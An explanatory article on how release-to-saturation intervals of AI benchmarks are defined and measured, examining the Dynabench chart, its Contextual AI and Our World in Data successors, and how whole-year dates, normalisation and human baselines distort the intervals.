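# How Long AI Benchmarks Last: The Datasets on Time from Release to Saturation

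## What is a release-to-saturation interval, and who has compiled them?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. MNIST, for example, is an old and well-known benchmark made up of images of handwritten digits. A system outputs a digit for each image, and its score is the share of images it gets right. The state of the art (SOTA) is the best result anyone has reported on the benchmark up to a given date, so it can rise over time but never fall. A human baseline is the score of a specified group of people on the same items. If a group of volunteers reads 98 of every 100 digits correctly, the human baseline is 98%, though a more careful group might have scored 99%.

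Scores on a popular benchmark tend to rise until they no longer distinguish good systems from better ones. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, and the release-to-saturation interval is the time from its publication to the date it counts as saturated. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) published the best-known chart on the subject in *Dynabench*, and wrote that machines once took decades to pass human performance on a benchmark but now routinely do so within a few years. Others have since put the time at one year, or at months. These claims are about durations, but the evidence for them is mostly curves of scores, and the people who drew the curves do not all define "saturated" the same way.

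### Three meanings of "saturated"

Measuring an interval requires a start date, an end event, and a record of results to check for that event. The main difficulty is defining the end event. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field has no agreed working definition of saturation. Some people use the term to mean near-human performance, some to mean a fixed ceiling, and some to mean the loss of any statistical difference between the best models.

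*Human-level crossing* is the first reported result at or above the human baseline. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 company blog post in which Douwe Kiela and three co-authors updated the Dynabench chart, uses this definition of saturation. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, by the language researcher Sebastian Ruder, also defines saturation as the point at which models exceed human performance. This crossing is easy to date and explain, but the date depends on which people took the test, and for many benchmarks nobody has properly measured human performance. More fundamentally, the best models may pass the human baseline and still differ clearly from one another, so the benchmark remains useful for comparing them. Akhtar and colleagues rejected the human-level definition partly for this reason. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* gives the example of optimisation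 problems, where a better solution may still be possible after a model beats the human record.

*Threshold crossing* is the first result above a fixed score. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, use a threshold of 80% accuracy, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) requires a score above 90%. A threshold needs no human test-takers, so it is easy to apply to dozens of benchmarks at once. But the same score can mean different things on different tests. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, point out that random guessing already scores 50% on a balanced test with two possible answers, and that mislabelled items can prevent any model from reaching a perfect score. If a fifth of an answer key were wrong, a flawless system would score about 80% and never cross a 90%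 threshold, so the interval would have no end date.

A benchmark reaches *loss of separation* when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best score observed. Akhtar and colleagues use this meaning, as does the text of the *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), which describes saturation as scores so high that a test can no longer distinguish between models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* uses this meaning alongside its 90% line, treating a benchmark as saturated when the standard deviation of scores among models of the same period goes to zero. A spread that shrinks towards zero has no obvious end date, so someone has to choose a cut-off before this meaning can yield a date.

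The condition about lying near the best score matters because the five best models can be just as indistinguishable at around 40% on a hard test as at 97%, without having mastered it. Akhtar and colleagues call the 40% case stagnation, and add that a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. They find the boundary hard to draw in practice because good estimates of a benchmark's noise and true ceiling rarely exist. Ott and colleagues list three reasons why a state-of-the-art curve may go flat: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores have reached the ceiling. Only the last counts as saturation. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, an interview about an earlier AI Index, uses the word more broadly, for any slowdown in yearly gains. Its example is ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark on which the best accuracy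 was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022.

### One leaderboard, three intervals

The end dates can be far apart, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a team publishes a benchmark of 400 questions in January 2020, along with the score of its own model A and a human baseline of 82% from a group of volunteers. Six more models follow.

| Date | Model | Score | State of the art | Gap between first and third |
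|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | A | 45% | 45% | – |
| November 2020 | B | 68% | 68% | – |
| July 2021 | C | 84% | 84% | 39 points |
| March 2022 | D | 91% | 91% | 23 points |
| October 2022 | E | 95% | 95% | 11 points |
| February 2023 | F | 96% | 96% | 5 points |
| September 2023 | G | 96% | 96% | 1 point |

Model C is the first to score above the human level of 82%, in July 2021, so the interval by that measure is 18 months. Model D is the first to pass the 90% threshold, in March 2022, which makes the interval 26 months.

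Loss of separation depends on the standard error of the scores. A score *s* on *n* questions has a standard error of roughly √(*s*(1−*s*)/*n*), which is 1.1 percentage points for a score of 95% on 400 questions. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a gap is unlikely to be due to chance if it exceeds about twice that, or 3 points. In February 2023 the third-best model still trails by 5 points, more than the margin of about 3.4 points for that pair, which is slightly wider because model D's score is lower. In September 2023, 44 months after release, the gap is 1 point and the top three models are too close to tell apart.

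The same benchmark therefore lasted 18, 26 or 44 months, depending on which date marks saturation. The three dates can also come in a different order. If the human baseline came from experts who score 93% instead of from the volunteers, the human-level crossing would move to October 2022, which is 33 months from release and after the threshold crossing. If the threshold were 80% instead of 90%, model C would cross it in July 2021.

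The start date can also vary. Contextual AI starts each curve from the best baseline in the paper that introduced the benchmark, whereas Ott and colleagues start from the first result in their database. If a database lacked model A and began with model B, the invented benchmark would appear to have reached human level in 8 months instead of 18. Missing a later result can lengthen the interval. If the database lacked only model C, the benchmark would appear to have reached human level in March 2022, after 26 months.

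Loss of separation is most exposed to missing results, because it requires scores from several strong models on the same benchmark after it has become easy. Deveci and Ataman observed that once a company's models score high on a benchmark, the company tends to report that benchmark less often for later models, or to drop it. Models F and G might then never appear on the leaderboard.

Time resolution also matters, especially for short intervals. Someone who recorded only the best score of each calendar year would see the invented benchmark appear in 2020 and pass human level in 2021, an interval of one year. But a benchmark released in one year and passed in the next could have lasted anywhere from a few days to almost two years. That error hardly affects a twenty-year interval, but for a six-month interval it can be as large as the interval itself.

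Statisticians call an interval censored if it is still running when data collection ends, so that they know only its minimum length. Someone who stopped collecting results from the invented leaderboard in December 2021 would know only that reaching 90% takes at least 23 months.

Real collections contain many such intervals. Of the 52 benchmarks in Deveci and Ataman's study, 27 had crossed 80% and 25 had not. Of those 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024. Deveci and Ataman took their scores from company pages they last consulted in late August 2025, so a benchmark from 2025 had had less than eight months to cross. They interpreted the pattern as a sign of rapid saturation and wrote that models had already surpassed nearly all benchmarks released before 2025. That claim is too strong, because 10 of the 25 uncrossed benchmarks were released before 2025. The other 15 date from 2025, so at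 most 37 of the 52 benchmarks are older, and more than a quarter of the older ones were still below 80%.

### The compilations

Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) presents the Contextual AI data for a general audience. Papers with Code, which appears twice in the table, is a website where researchers collected benchmark results from published papers.

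| Compilation | Year | Benchmarks | Source of results | Meaning of "saturated" | Time resolution | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiela and colleagues, Dynabench chart | 2021 | a handful of popular ones | published results | human-level crossing | curves over calendar time | curves |
| Ott and colleagues | 2022 | 3,765 | Papers with Code | reaching a ceiling, estimated from the results themselves | month or year | curves and maps |
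| Stanford HAI, AI Index interview | results to 2022 | about 50 examined, over 20 reported | yearly best results | stalled yearly gains | year | year-on-year comparisons |
| Contextual AI | 2023 | the 2021 set plus newer language benchmarks | benchmark papers, Papers with Code | human-level crossing | curves over calendar time | curves |
| Our World in Data | 2024 | 12 | Contextual AI | none given; human performance is the zero line | dated scores, 1998–2023 | data series and curves |
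| Deveci and Ataman | 2025 | 52 | reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | threshold crossing, 80% | release year | counts of crossed and uncrossed |
| Stanford HAI, AI Index 2026 | 2026 | 11 in the main chart | AI Index team | loss of separation in the text, human baseline in the chart | one point a year, 2012–2025 | curves |
| Akhtar and colleagues | 2026 | 60 | public leaderboards | loss of separation | one snapshot, with benchmark age in months | an index from 0 to 1 |

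As the last column shows, none of these works includes a list of intervals. They mention intervals only in the running text, as when Kiela and colleagues say that GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, "saturated within a year". Other durations have to be read off a curve or calculated from the underlying scores. Neither method works for Deveci and Ataman's counts or Akhtar and colleagues' index, because neither source gives the date on which a benchmark reached saturation.

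The evidence is also narrower than the table suggests, because some of its eight rows are related. Contextual AI added its new curves to the 2021 chart, and Our World in Data took its series from Contextual AI with minor processing, so these three rows share any errors in the 2021 chart. The two Stanford rows are editions of one project.

*Benchmarks that have been killed by LLM based systems* (UMBC Center for AI, 2025) describes Killed by LLM, a public list of benchmarks that systems built on large language models (LLMs) have largely solved since 2018. A benchmark counts as "killed" when it no longer marks the frontier of what AI can do, though it may still be a useful tool. This criterion is looser than those of the other collections because no score or statistical test determines when a benchmark has met it.

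### The claim under test

In its usual strong form, the claim is that release-to-saturation intervals fell from more than a decade to a year or less. Ruder gives the clearest numbers for it. Reading the 2021 chart, he puts the time to saturation at more than 20 years for MNIST and Switchboard (a benchmark of transcribed telephone conversations) and at one to two years for GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 (a reading-comprehension test). He concludes that benchmarks no longer last for decades. The long intervals in this comparison come from only two benchmarks, both much older than the two with short intervals.

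Contextual AI adds that SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder replacement, saturated even faster than GLUE. But it also notes that after GPT-3, researchers began to test models with few or no worked examples and built much harder benchmarks, whose curves were slightly less steep. By Contextual AI's account, then, the shortening had already paused once by 2023.

Later versions of the claim go further. The strongest wording is Leopold Aschenbrenner's, in a June 2024 essay reposted on the web page *Dynamic Layout*. He wrote that cracking a widely used benchmark once took decades, but "now it feels like mere months", which he presents as an impression. Stanford HAI is firmer in the chapter highlights of its 2026 report, stating that tests meant to stay challenging for years are "saturated in months". A few pages later, however, in the discussion of benchmarking, it writes that harder tests often stay useful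 for "only a few years". Kiela and colleagues also wrote of a few years in 2021, so benchmark lifespans have shortened since then only if the figure of months is right.

Two related claims are easy to confuse with this one. Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, wrote in TIME that AI can now recognise images and speech better than humans, a claim that doesn't include how long this took from a benchmark's release. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, argue that most benchmarks saturate too quickly to be used to study long-run trends, and propose a statistical method for stitching benchmarks together. Benchmarks could saturate too quickly for that purpose even if the typical interval had stayed the same for ten years.

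## What does the Dynabench chart show, and how was it drawn?

The chart is on the first page of a June 2021 conference paper by Kiela and colleagues about Dynabench, a web platform where people write test questions intended to fool a current AI model. It plots benchmark scores against calendar time. The scores are rescaled so that benchmarks with different metrics can share one axis, with each benchmark's first result at −1 and its human baseline at 0. A benchmark's curve rises as researchers report better results and reaches 0 when a system matches the human baseline.

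In the caption, Kiela and colleagues describe the benchmarks only as "popular", and the paper has no table of the plotted values. Christopher Potts, a co-author, included the chart in a set of lecture slides (Potts, 2021) and labeled six curves: MNIST, Switchboard, ImageNet, SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0 and GLUE. In SQuAD 1.1 a system has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, and SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage doesn't answer. The time axis has labels from 2000 to 2020. Potts titled the slide "Benchmarks saturate faster than ever", a stronger claim than the one in the paper.

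### Six benchmarks, all of them beaten

Members of the team stated some of the durations in other publications. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), the post that launched the platform, gives about 18 years for MNIST, about six for ImageNet and about one for GLUE. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022), a later paper about the platform, gives only "several years" for MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet, and "about a year" for SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE. *AI vs. Humans*, a chart and table that the data-visualisation site Voronoi made from the data of the 2023 update, gives the calendar years in which systems reached human level. The table below lists those years next to the team's durations, using the more precise figure where the team gave two.

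| Benchmark | Published | Human level matched | Time taken, in the team's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 1992 | 2017 | several years |
| MNIST | 1998 | 2018 | about 18 years |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 2015 | about six years |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | 2018 | about a year |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018 | 2018 | – |
| GLUE | 2018 | 2020 | about a year |

The years in the third column are too rough to show how long each benchmark lasted. Eighteen years after MNIST's release in 1998 is 2016, but the table has 2018. If GLUE lasted about a year, systems passed its human baseline in 2019, but the table has 2020. Voronoi has a single row for both versions of SQuAD, so the 2018 listed for SQuAD 2.0 may belong to SQuAD 1.1.

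All six benchmarks had reached zero before the paper came out, so the chart has no censored intervals. A set of only beaten benchmarks can't show how many others of the same age were still unbeaten, which limits what it can reveal about a trend. Kiela and colleagues do discuss unbeaten tests, but the chart leaves them out. On Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a set of inference problems that people had written to defeat particular models, GPT-3 scored barely above random guessing when given only a few worked examples. Systems also remained far behind people on SQuAD-format questions that annotators had written to defeat a model.

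The three older benchmarks test image or speech recognition, while the three newer ones test the reading of English text. Six curves are too few to separate the effect of age from the effect of task. Perhaps benchmarks of every kind had begun to saturate faster, or perhaps text benchmarks of this type would have saturated quickly in any period that had modern language models. Meta AI chose language tasks for the platform's launch because, in its view, language processing "suffers most from rapid benchmark saturation". The three newer benchmarks are also not fully independent cases, since SQuAD 2.0 is a revision of SQuAD 1.1.

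### What the team wanted the chart for

Kiela and colleagues open their introduction with the claim they draw from the chart, that reaching human level once took decades and now takes a few years. They then argue that reaching human level on these tests means much less than it seems to. Systems that outscore people on a benchmark fail simple examples from outside it, because test sets contain accidental regularities that a system can exploit. Meta AI gives an example from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), in which a system decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. A model can do well there without using the first sentence. In tests that ask questions about pictures, "2" is very often the right answer to a question beginning "how much".

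Kiela made the point more bluntly in a *Science* feature excerpted in Slashdot's *Computers Ace IQ Tests But Still Make Dumb Mistakes*. He said that benchmarks "made it look like our models were already better than humans", but that everyone in the field knew the problem was far from solved. So although the team used the human baseline as the endpoint in its chart, it did not believe that a system that passed it had human ability. A short interval may therefore partly reflect how many shortcuts a test contained, as well as how quickly systems improved.

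To address this, the team proposed to keep renewing the test. On Dynabench, an annotator writes an example, and a strong current model answers it immediately. If the answer is wrong, other people check that the example is fair. The verified examples form a new dataset, researchers train better models on it, and annotators try to fool those models in the next round. Kiela and colleagues report that systems scoring above 90% on SNLI and a similar dataset, MultiNLI, could not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds of ANLI. In the platform's first four tasks, the share of examples that fooled the model and passed the human check ranged from 33% for inference to 44% for hate speech.

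Adversarial data collection is expensive. A validated ANLI example cost close to $1.00, against about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. Kiela and colleagues use the speed of saturation to help justify the expense, suggesting that adversarial datasets may last longer as benchmarks and so could be worth the extra money. Meta AI went further and wrote that the process "cannot saturate". That can be true only of the process as a whole, because each round produces a fixed dataset, which can saturate. Meta AI itself wrote that a new round can start once new models are no longer fooled by most or all of the examples that fooled the old ones.

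Six well-known saturated test sets are enough to persuade people that fixed test sets saturate. Estimating how benchmark lifetimes changed over the years would have required a rule for choosing the benchmarks, and the paper has no such rule.

### The 2023 update

Two years later, Kiela and three co-authors called the chart "hopelessly outdated" on Contextual AI's blog. The field had moved to large language models, and they wanted newer tests. The post shows the original chart, then a new one for recent language benchmarks, then the new results overlaid on the original.

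The data now cover twelve benchmarks, which Our World in Data lists in its republished version of the series. The six additions are all tests for language models:

- SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE;
- HellaSwag, in which a system predicts how a described scene continues;
- MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects;
- GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems in words;
- HumanEval, a set of programming problems;
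- BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of tasks on which earlier models did worse than people.

Unlike the original, this collection includes curves that have not reached human performance. Contextual AI calls HellaSwag "basically solved" but singles out BIG-Bench Hard as a benchmark where models still lag well behind people. Voronoi lists 2023 as the year models passed human performance on HellaSwag, and "N/A" for both GSM8K and HumanEval.

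Contextual AI draws a more modest conclusion from the overlay than Potts's heading does. It argues that the time from a benchmark's introduction to its solution is still very different from what it was "before the AI revolution". This compares two eras, so it would hold even if benchmarks had lasted about two decades before the change and about two years ever since, with no further shortening. Thrush and colleagues make a stronger claim, that benchmarks had been saturating "with increasing speed", but their evidence also consists of an older group of three benchmarks and a newer group of three.

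### The formula, worked through

The caption of 2021 mentions only "initial performance" at minus one. The starting point of the 2023 post, the best baseline in the benchmark's own paper, is more exact. A baseline here means a result from one of the systems that the benchmark's creators tried on it themselves. For any later result X, Contextual AI computes

normalised score = (X − Human) / |Start − Human|

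The vertical bars mean the absolute value, which is the size of the difference without its sign. The denominator is the gap between machine and human performance when the benchmark appeared, and the numerator is the gap that remains.

Suppose a benchmark has a human baseline of 90% and the best system in the original paper scored 50%, so the initial gap is 40 points. A later system that scores 80% is 10 points short of the baseline, and −10/40 is −0.25. On a second benchmark, the human baseline is also 90%, but the first system scored 80%, so the initial gap is only 10 points. A later system that scores 87.5% is 2.5 points short, and −2.5/10 is also −0.25. The two results sit at the same height on the chart because each closed three quarters of the original gap, although scores rose 30 points on the first benchmark and only 7.5 on the second. Voronoi relabels the same scale so that the start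 is 0% and human performance is 100%, which makes both results 75%. That is easier to read, but readers could mistake it for the percentage of correct answers, which was 80% on the first benchmark and 87.5% on the second.

A small initial gap also makes a curve more sensitive to errors in the human baseline. If a more careful measurement had put people at 87% on both tests, the first result would move only from −0.25 to −0.19, but the second would move from −0.25 to +0.07. The second result would then be above human level instead of three quarters of the way there.

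The printed formula works only for metrics on which higher is better. Researchers usually score speech recognition by the share of words a system gets wrong, and often report errors for image recognition too. If people get 5% of words wrong, the first system 20% and a later one 8%, the formula gives the first system (20 − 5)/15, or +1, and the later one (8 − 5)/15, or +0.2. The curve would start at the top and fall as systems improved, and a system better than people would fall below zero. Reversing the sign of the result fixes this. So does converting errors to accuracies first, which turns the three numbers into 95, 80 and 92 and gives the later system (92 − 95)/15, or −0.2. Kiela and colleagues say that every curve starts at minus one, so they must have used one of these fixes for any benchmark they recorded in errors, but the explanation in the 2023 post leaves the step out.

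The trouble comes from the absolute value. With Human − Start as the denominator, the formula gives the right sign for accuracies and errors alike:

normalised score = (X − Human) / (Human − Start)

Neither version works for a benchmark whose first system equalled the human baseline, because the denominator is then zero. If the first system did better than people, there is no gap to close and the scale is meaningless. The chart can therefore include only benchmarks on which the first system did worse than people.

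### Reading an interval off a curve

On this chart, the time from release to saturation, meaning human-level performance, is the horizontal distance from a benchmark's first point to the first later point at or above zero. The first system's score does not affect this distance. A weaker baseline in the original paper widens the starting gap to the human score and changes the height of every later point, but a system still reaches zero on the day it equals the human score. A different human score could move that date by years.

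Voronoi plots each best result as a point on a rising line. The points matter more than the line between them, because the line can cross zero at a date when there was no result. If the best result was −0.5 in January 2014 and the next was +0.1 in January 2016, a straight line between them would cross zero in September 2015, even though no recorded result matched people until 2016. The scale also makes short intervals hard to read. If twenty years fill ten centimetres, the difference between a benchmark that lasted nine months and one that lasted fifteen is 2.5 millimetres.

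A curve may also start in the wrong place. Switchboard dates from 1992, but the earliest point in the data that Our World in Data republished is from 1998. On those data, the Switchboard curve starts at least six years after release, so its length understates how long the benchmark lasted. The curve reaches zero in 2017 and so spans at most about 19 years, whereas Ruder read the benchmark's lifetime as more than 20, which fits the publication date better. Correcting the start would lengthen one of the old intervals and widen the contrast with the new ones.

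A curve's height above zero gives almost no information about time, and heights can't be compared between benchmarks. On the first of the two imaginary benchmarks above, where the initial gap was 40 points, +0.2 means 8 points better than people. On the second, where the gap was 10 points, it means 2 points better. The highest possible value also differs, since a perfect score of 100% is 10/40, or +0.25, on the first benchmark and 10/10, or +1, on the second. Someone who sees the first curve go flat at +0.25 while the second is still climbing at +0.5 could therefore mistake a perfect score for stalled research.

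Every finished curve climbs from −1 to 0, so its average slope up to the human line is one divided by the interval in years. A benchmark that lasted one year has a slope of 1 per year, and one that lasted 18 years has a slope of about 0.06. The slope of an unfinished curve doesn't reliably show how long the interval will be. If systems have gone from −1 to −0.25 in three years, the average slope so far is 0.25 per year, and at that rate they would reach human level in one more year. But the last quarter of the gap may contain the hardest questions, or mislabelled ones, and could take far longer.

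### Why the newer curves were less steep

Contextual AI reported slightly flatter curves for the benchmarks after SuperGLUE. Flatter curves mean that the benchmarks that reached saturation took longer to get there, which fits badly with the simplest reading of the chart.

Contextual AI gave two reasons for the flatter curves, which were harder tests and a change in how researchers tested models. Developers typically prepared a model for GLUE by training it further on thousands of examples from the benchmark's own training set, while GPT-3 could pick up a task from a handful of worked examples in its prompt. A model with less preparation for a test will usually score lower on it. Either change could have flattened the curves without any slowdown in the underlying technology. Because both happened at about the same time, the curves can't show how much each contributed.

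This also affects the date of a crossing, since a specially trained system can reach human level on a benchmark before a general model working from a few examples does. The post gives no rule for which kind of result goes on a curve. According to the post, Papers with Code made results much easier to find, but leaderboards supposedly reporting the same thing had ranked language models very differently, because tiny changes in a metric can produce very different results. A crossing that depends on a single reported score at the human line is exposed to this problem.

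Despite the flattening, Contextual AI's post describes the newer tests as "again rapidly approaching saturation". It gives no slopes or durations, so readers can judge the size of the slowdown and the recovery only by eye.

### The missing human scores for HumanEval and GSM8K

The formula needs a human score for every point on the chart. Contextual AI includes HumanEval and GSM8K in its data but doesn't state the human score for either, or explain whether people took the tests or the team chose a number itself, such as 100%. Voronoi prints "N/A" for both, which could mean that no system had reached the human score by then or that no human score had been measured.

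The choice of human score has a large effect on when a benchmark counts as saturated. Suppose the best baseline in the paper that introduced a programming benchmark solved 30% of the problems and a later model solves 65%. With a human score of 100%, the later model has closed half the gap and stands at −0.5, and the benchmark will count as saturated only when some model solves every problem. With a human score of 80%, the model stands at −0.3. With a human score of 60%, it stands at +0.17, which is above the line, so the benchmark already counts as saturated.

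Anyone who has the plotted value *n* of a result, together with its raw score X and the starting score, can recover the missing number by turning the formula round:

Human = (X + *n* × Start) / (1 + *n*)

For the model at −0.5, this gives (65 − 15)/0.5 = 100. The method fails only for the first point of a curve, where *n* is −1 and the denominator is zero. It can show which number the team used for HumanEval and GSM8K, but not whether any programmer or pupil ever achieved that score.

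## How did the chart become an Our World in Data series?

Our World in Data, a website that presents research data to general readers, used a chart of this design before Contextual AI updated it. Max Roser based part of Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) on one, with each AI system's first result at −100 and human performance at 0. He wrote that AI systems were by then beating people on tests in every domain shown, from handwriting recognition to language understanding.

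Roser also warned in an endnote that although the chart does show development speeding up, "one should not overstate this point". Later users of the chart have mostly left this warning out. How fast a line rises depends partly on when researchers began comparing machines with people. Roser noted that progress in language understanding would look much slower if they had started testing it much earlier.

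The six benchmarks in the 2021 chart support his point. According to Voronoi's table, they were released between 1992 and 2018, and systems reached human level on all six between 2015 and 2020. Since the release dates span 26 years and the end dates only five, most of the difference between long and short intervals comes from when the tests were released. If GLUE had come out in 1998 and systems had still reached human level on it in 2020, its line would have run for 22 years, though an earlier GLUE might have drawn researchers to the problem sooner.

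The World Economic Forum (2022) republished Roser's article the same month. In that version, the chart's heading was that AI systems' language and image recognition capabilities are "now comparable to those of humans". In Our World in Data's current version, the heading is that these capabilities "have developed very rapidly". The milder wording fits the evidence better, since Roser wrote that the systems' performance outside the tests was mixed.

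### The record of April 2024

According to the metadata in Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), the site's staff consulted Contextual AI's post and created the record for the present series on 2 April 2024. They gave the dataset the title of the 2021 Dynabench paper but cited the 2023 post as its source, so anyone who looks up the title will find a paper with only half of the twelve benchmarks. The metadata also include a Contextual AI copyright notice and mark the data as not redistributable, which complicates publishing intervals together with the values behind them.

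Our World in Data describes its processing as "minor". The only step it documents for this series is that staff reviewed what each benchmark mainly tests and assigned it to a capability, which gave the line its name. The series also differs from the source post in using a scale from −100 to 0 instead of −1 to 0, which only moves the decimal point, and in giving every date as a whole year. Our World in Data doesn't explain whether its staff dropped the months or received the data without them.

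The series has values for 19 different years. Every year from 2009 onwards has at least one value, but between 1998 and 2008 only 1998, 2002, 2003 and 2006 do. Of the twelve benchmarks, only MNIST and Switchboard existed before 2009, so the long, slow stretch at the left of the chart is based on results from four years for two tests. A line drawn through so few points looks smooth even if the actual results changed in jumps.

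The data in the series ended in 2023 when it first appeared, and still did in the copy of November 2026. Our World in Data edited the record in April, May and August 2026 without adding a year of data. The metadata set an update period of 365 days, but the November copy gives 2 April 2024 as the last update and 13 December 2026 as the next one expected, more than two and a half years later. A benchmark that models first beat in 2024 or later therefore still appears as an unfinished line, with its interval censored at 2023.

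### What whole years do to an interval

A release dated 2018 and a human-level crossing dated 2019 can be anywhere from one day to almost two years apart. In general, for year labels *a* and *b*, the true interval is between *b* − *a* − 1 and *b* − *a* + 1 years. Truncating dates to the year and rounding them to the nearest year give the same bounds. The table applies these bounds to five of the original benchmarks, using Voronoi's years for the crossings.

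| Benchmark | Release | Crossing | Difference | Possible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | 2018 | 20 years | 19 to 21 years |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 2015 | 6 years | 5 to 7 years |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | 2018 | 2 years | 1 to 3 years |
| GLUE | 2018 | 2020 | 2 years | 1 to 3 years |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018 | 2018 | 0 years | less than 1 year |

The uncertainty is a twentieth of the interval for MNIST and half of it for GLUE. Even allowing for rounding, MNIST lasted about two decades and GLUE at most three years. But rounding could change the order of the shorter intervals, because SQuAD 1.1 could have lasted nearly three times as long as GLUE, or the reverse. Rounding can't explain why GLUE's labels don't match Contextual AI's figure of within a year, so the two accounts must differ about which result counted as the crossing.

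Dates given as whole years are least useful for testing the newest version of the claim, that benchmarks now last only months. A benchmark that lasts exactly twelve months gets a difference of one year. A benchmark that lasts six months gets a difference of zero if it comes out in the first half of the year and one if it comes out in the second, so about half of all six-month benchmarks would look the same as twelve-month ones. These errors would largely average out across several hundred benchmarks, since whole-year dates lengthen some intervals and shorten others, but the chart's twelve lines, some of them unfinished, are too few for that.

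### Benchmarks renamed as abilities

The names of the chart's twelve lines affect how people read it more than the dates do, because the lines are named after abilities instead of tests.

| Benchmark | Name of the line |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwriting recognition |
| Switchboard | Speech recognition |
| ImageNet | Image recognition |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Reading comprehension |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension with unanswerable questions |
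| GLUE | Language understanding |
| SuperGLUE | Nuanced language interpretation |
| HellaSwag | Predictive reasoning |
| MMLU | General knowledge tests |
| GSM8K | Math problem-solving |
| HumanEval | Code generation |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Complex reasoning |

The new names help general readers, few of whom know what SQuAD is, but they suggest broader abilities than the old ones did. MNIST consists of single handwritten digits, and a system can do better than people on it without being able to read a letter or a doctor's note. When a line called "Handwriting recognition" passes zero, readers will naturally conclude that machines now read handwriting better than people do. Of the twelve names, only "General knowledge tests" indicates that the line is about a test. Our World in Data claims less in the chart's subtitle, where it explains that crossing zero means the AI "scored more points than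 humans".

The newsletter essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* objects to the same inference in a *Nature* headline based on an AI Index graph. It argues that readers should be very skeptical of such headlines, because they rest on scores from particular benchmarks that are named after broad abilities.

Renaming a test after an ability also changes what an interval appears to measure, because an ability has no release date. A line called "GLUE" starts in 2018 because the test came out that year. Calling the same line "Language understanding" suggests that machines began to learn language in 2018 and matched people two years later, although researchers had worked on the problem for decades. Roser's warning about starting dates applies here too, and the new names make it easier to forget.

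The names on the chart also make two pairs of related tests, GLUE with SuperGLUE and SQuAD 1.1 with SQuAD 2.0, look like four separate abilities. "Nuanced language interpretation" starts at −100 because researchers wrote a harder test, rather than because they had discovered a new skill that machines lacked.

### Charts of a single benchmark

Our World in Data also publishes charts of single benchmarks. *ImageNet* (2024) uses results from Papers with Code to plot top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a model's first guess is the correct label. The site describes its processing of these data as "major", compared with "minor" for the twelve-line series. *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* uses results from the research organisation Epoch AI. It covers 300 expert-written mathematics problems and leaves out the benchmark's 50 hardest. *Highest MMLU score achieved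 by an AI model, by country of origin* (2026) also uses data from Epoch AI.

None of these charts gives the time from release to saturation, but they show the original percentages, so they are better than the twelve-line chart for finding when a score crossed a threshold. The user has to choose the threshold and look up the benchmark's release date.

### The figure in the International AI Safety Report

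The most prominent chart related to the twelve-line one is in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which had 96 expert contributors and went to governments before a summit in Paris. It compares AI and human performance on selected benchmarks from 1998 to 2024. The caption cites the 2021 Dynabench paper for MNIST, Switchboard, ImageNet, both versions of SQuAD and GLUE, and separate papers for the rest. It doesn't cite Our World in Data or Contextual AI, so the figure seems to derive separately from the 2021 chart rather than copy the twelve-line series.

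An earlier version appeared in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). It included the original six benchmarks plus four that the experts added: MMLU, BIG-Bench, GPQA (science questions that people without PhD-level expertise can't answer even with internet access) and MATH (mathematics problems that range from primary school to international competitions). Of these four, only MMLU is also in the Our World in Data series, which uses only the harder subset of BIG-Bench. The interim caption shows how much judgement goes into assigning benchmarks to abilities, since it places MNIST under computer vision and lists MMLU twice, under language understanding and general evaluation.

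Neither edition lists durations, but the discussion of MATH allows a rough estimate of about three years from release to saturation. General-purpose systems scored around 5% when the benchmark came out in 2021, and OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% three years later. The *International AI Safety Report* equates o1's result with the score of a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The interim edition adds that GPT-4 seemed to score 42.5% two years after release, and that later work with the same model raised the figure to 84.3%. Better ways of using the model thus account for almost half of the rise from 5% to 94.8%. How long a benchmark lasts therefore depends on such methods as well as on new models.

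The experts drew a fairly cautious conclusion. In the interim edition, they wrote in a heading that general-purpose AI had advanced "increasingly rapidly". In the corresponding passage of the 2025 edition, they called progress rapid and wrote that on some recent benchmarks models had gone from performing poorly to surpassing people, often experts, "within a short period of time". They did not compare older and newer intervals there. They also pointed out that some early results came from systems that were not general-purpose. Some of the older curves therefore show how long specialists took to build a machine for one task, while the newer ones show how long general models took to become good at a task among many others.

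Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, dropped much of this caution when it shared the figure. The firm told its readers that the graph illustrates an "accelerating pace". It also said that AI can now equal or better human performance "within a matter of months", although the MATH example took about three years.

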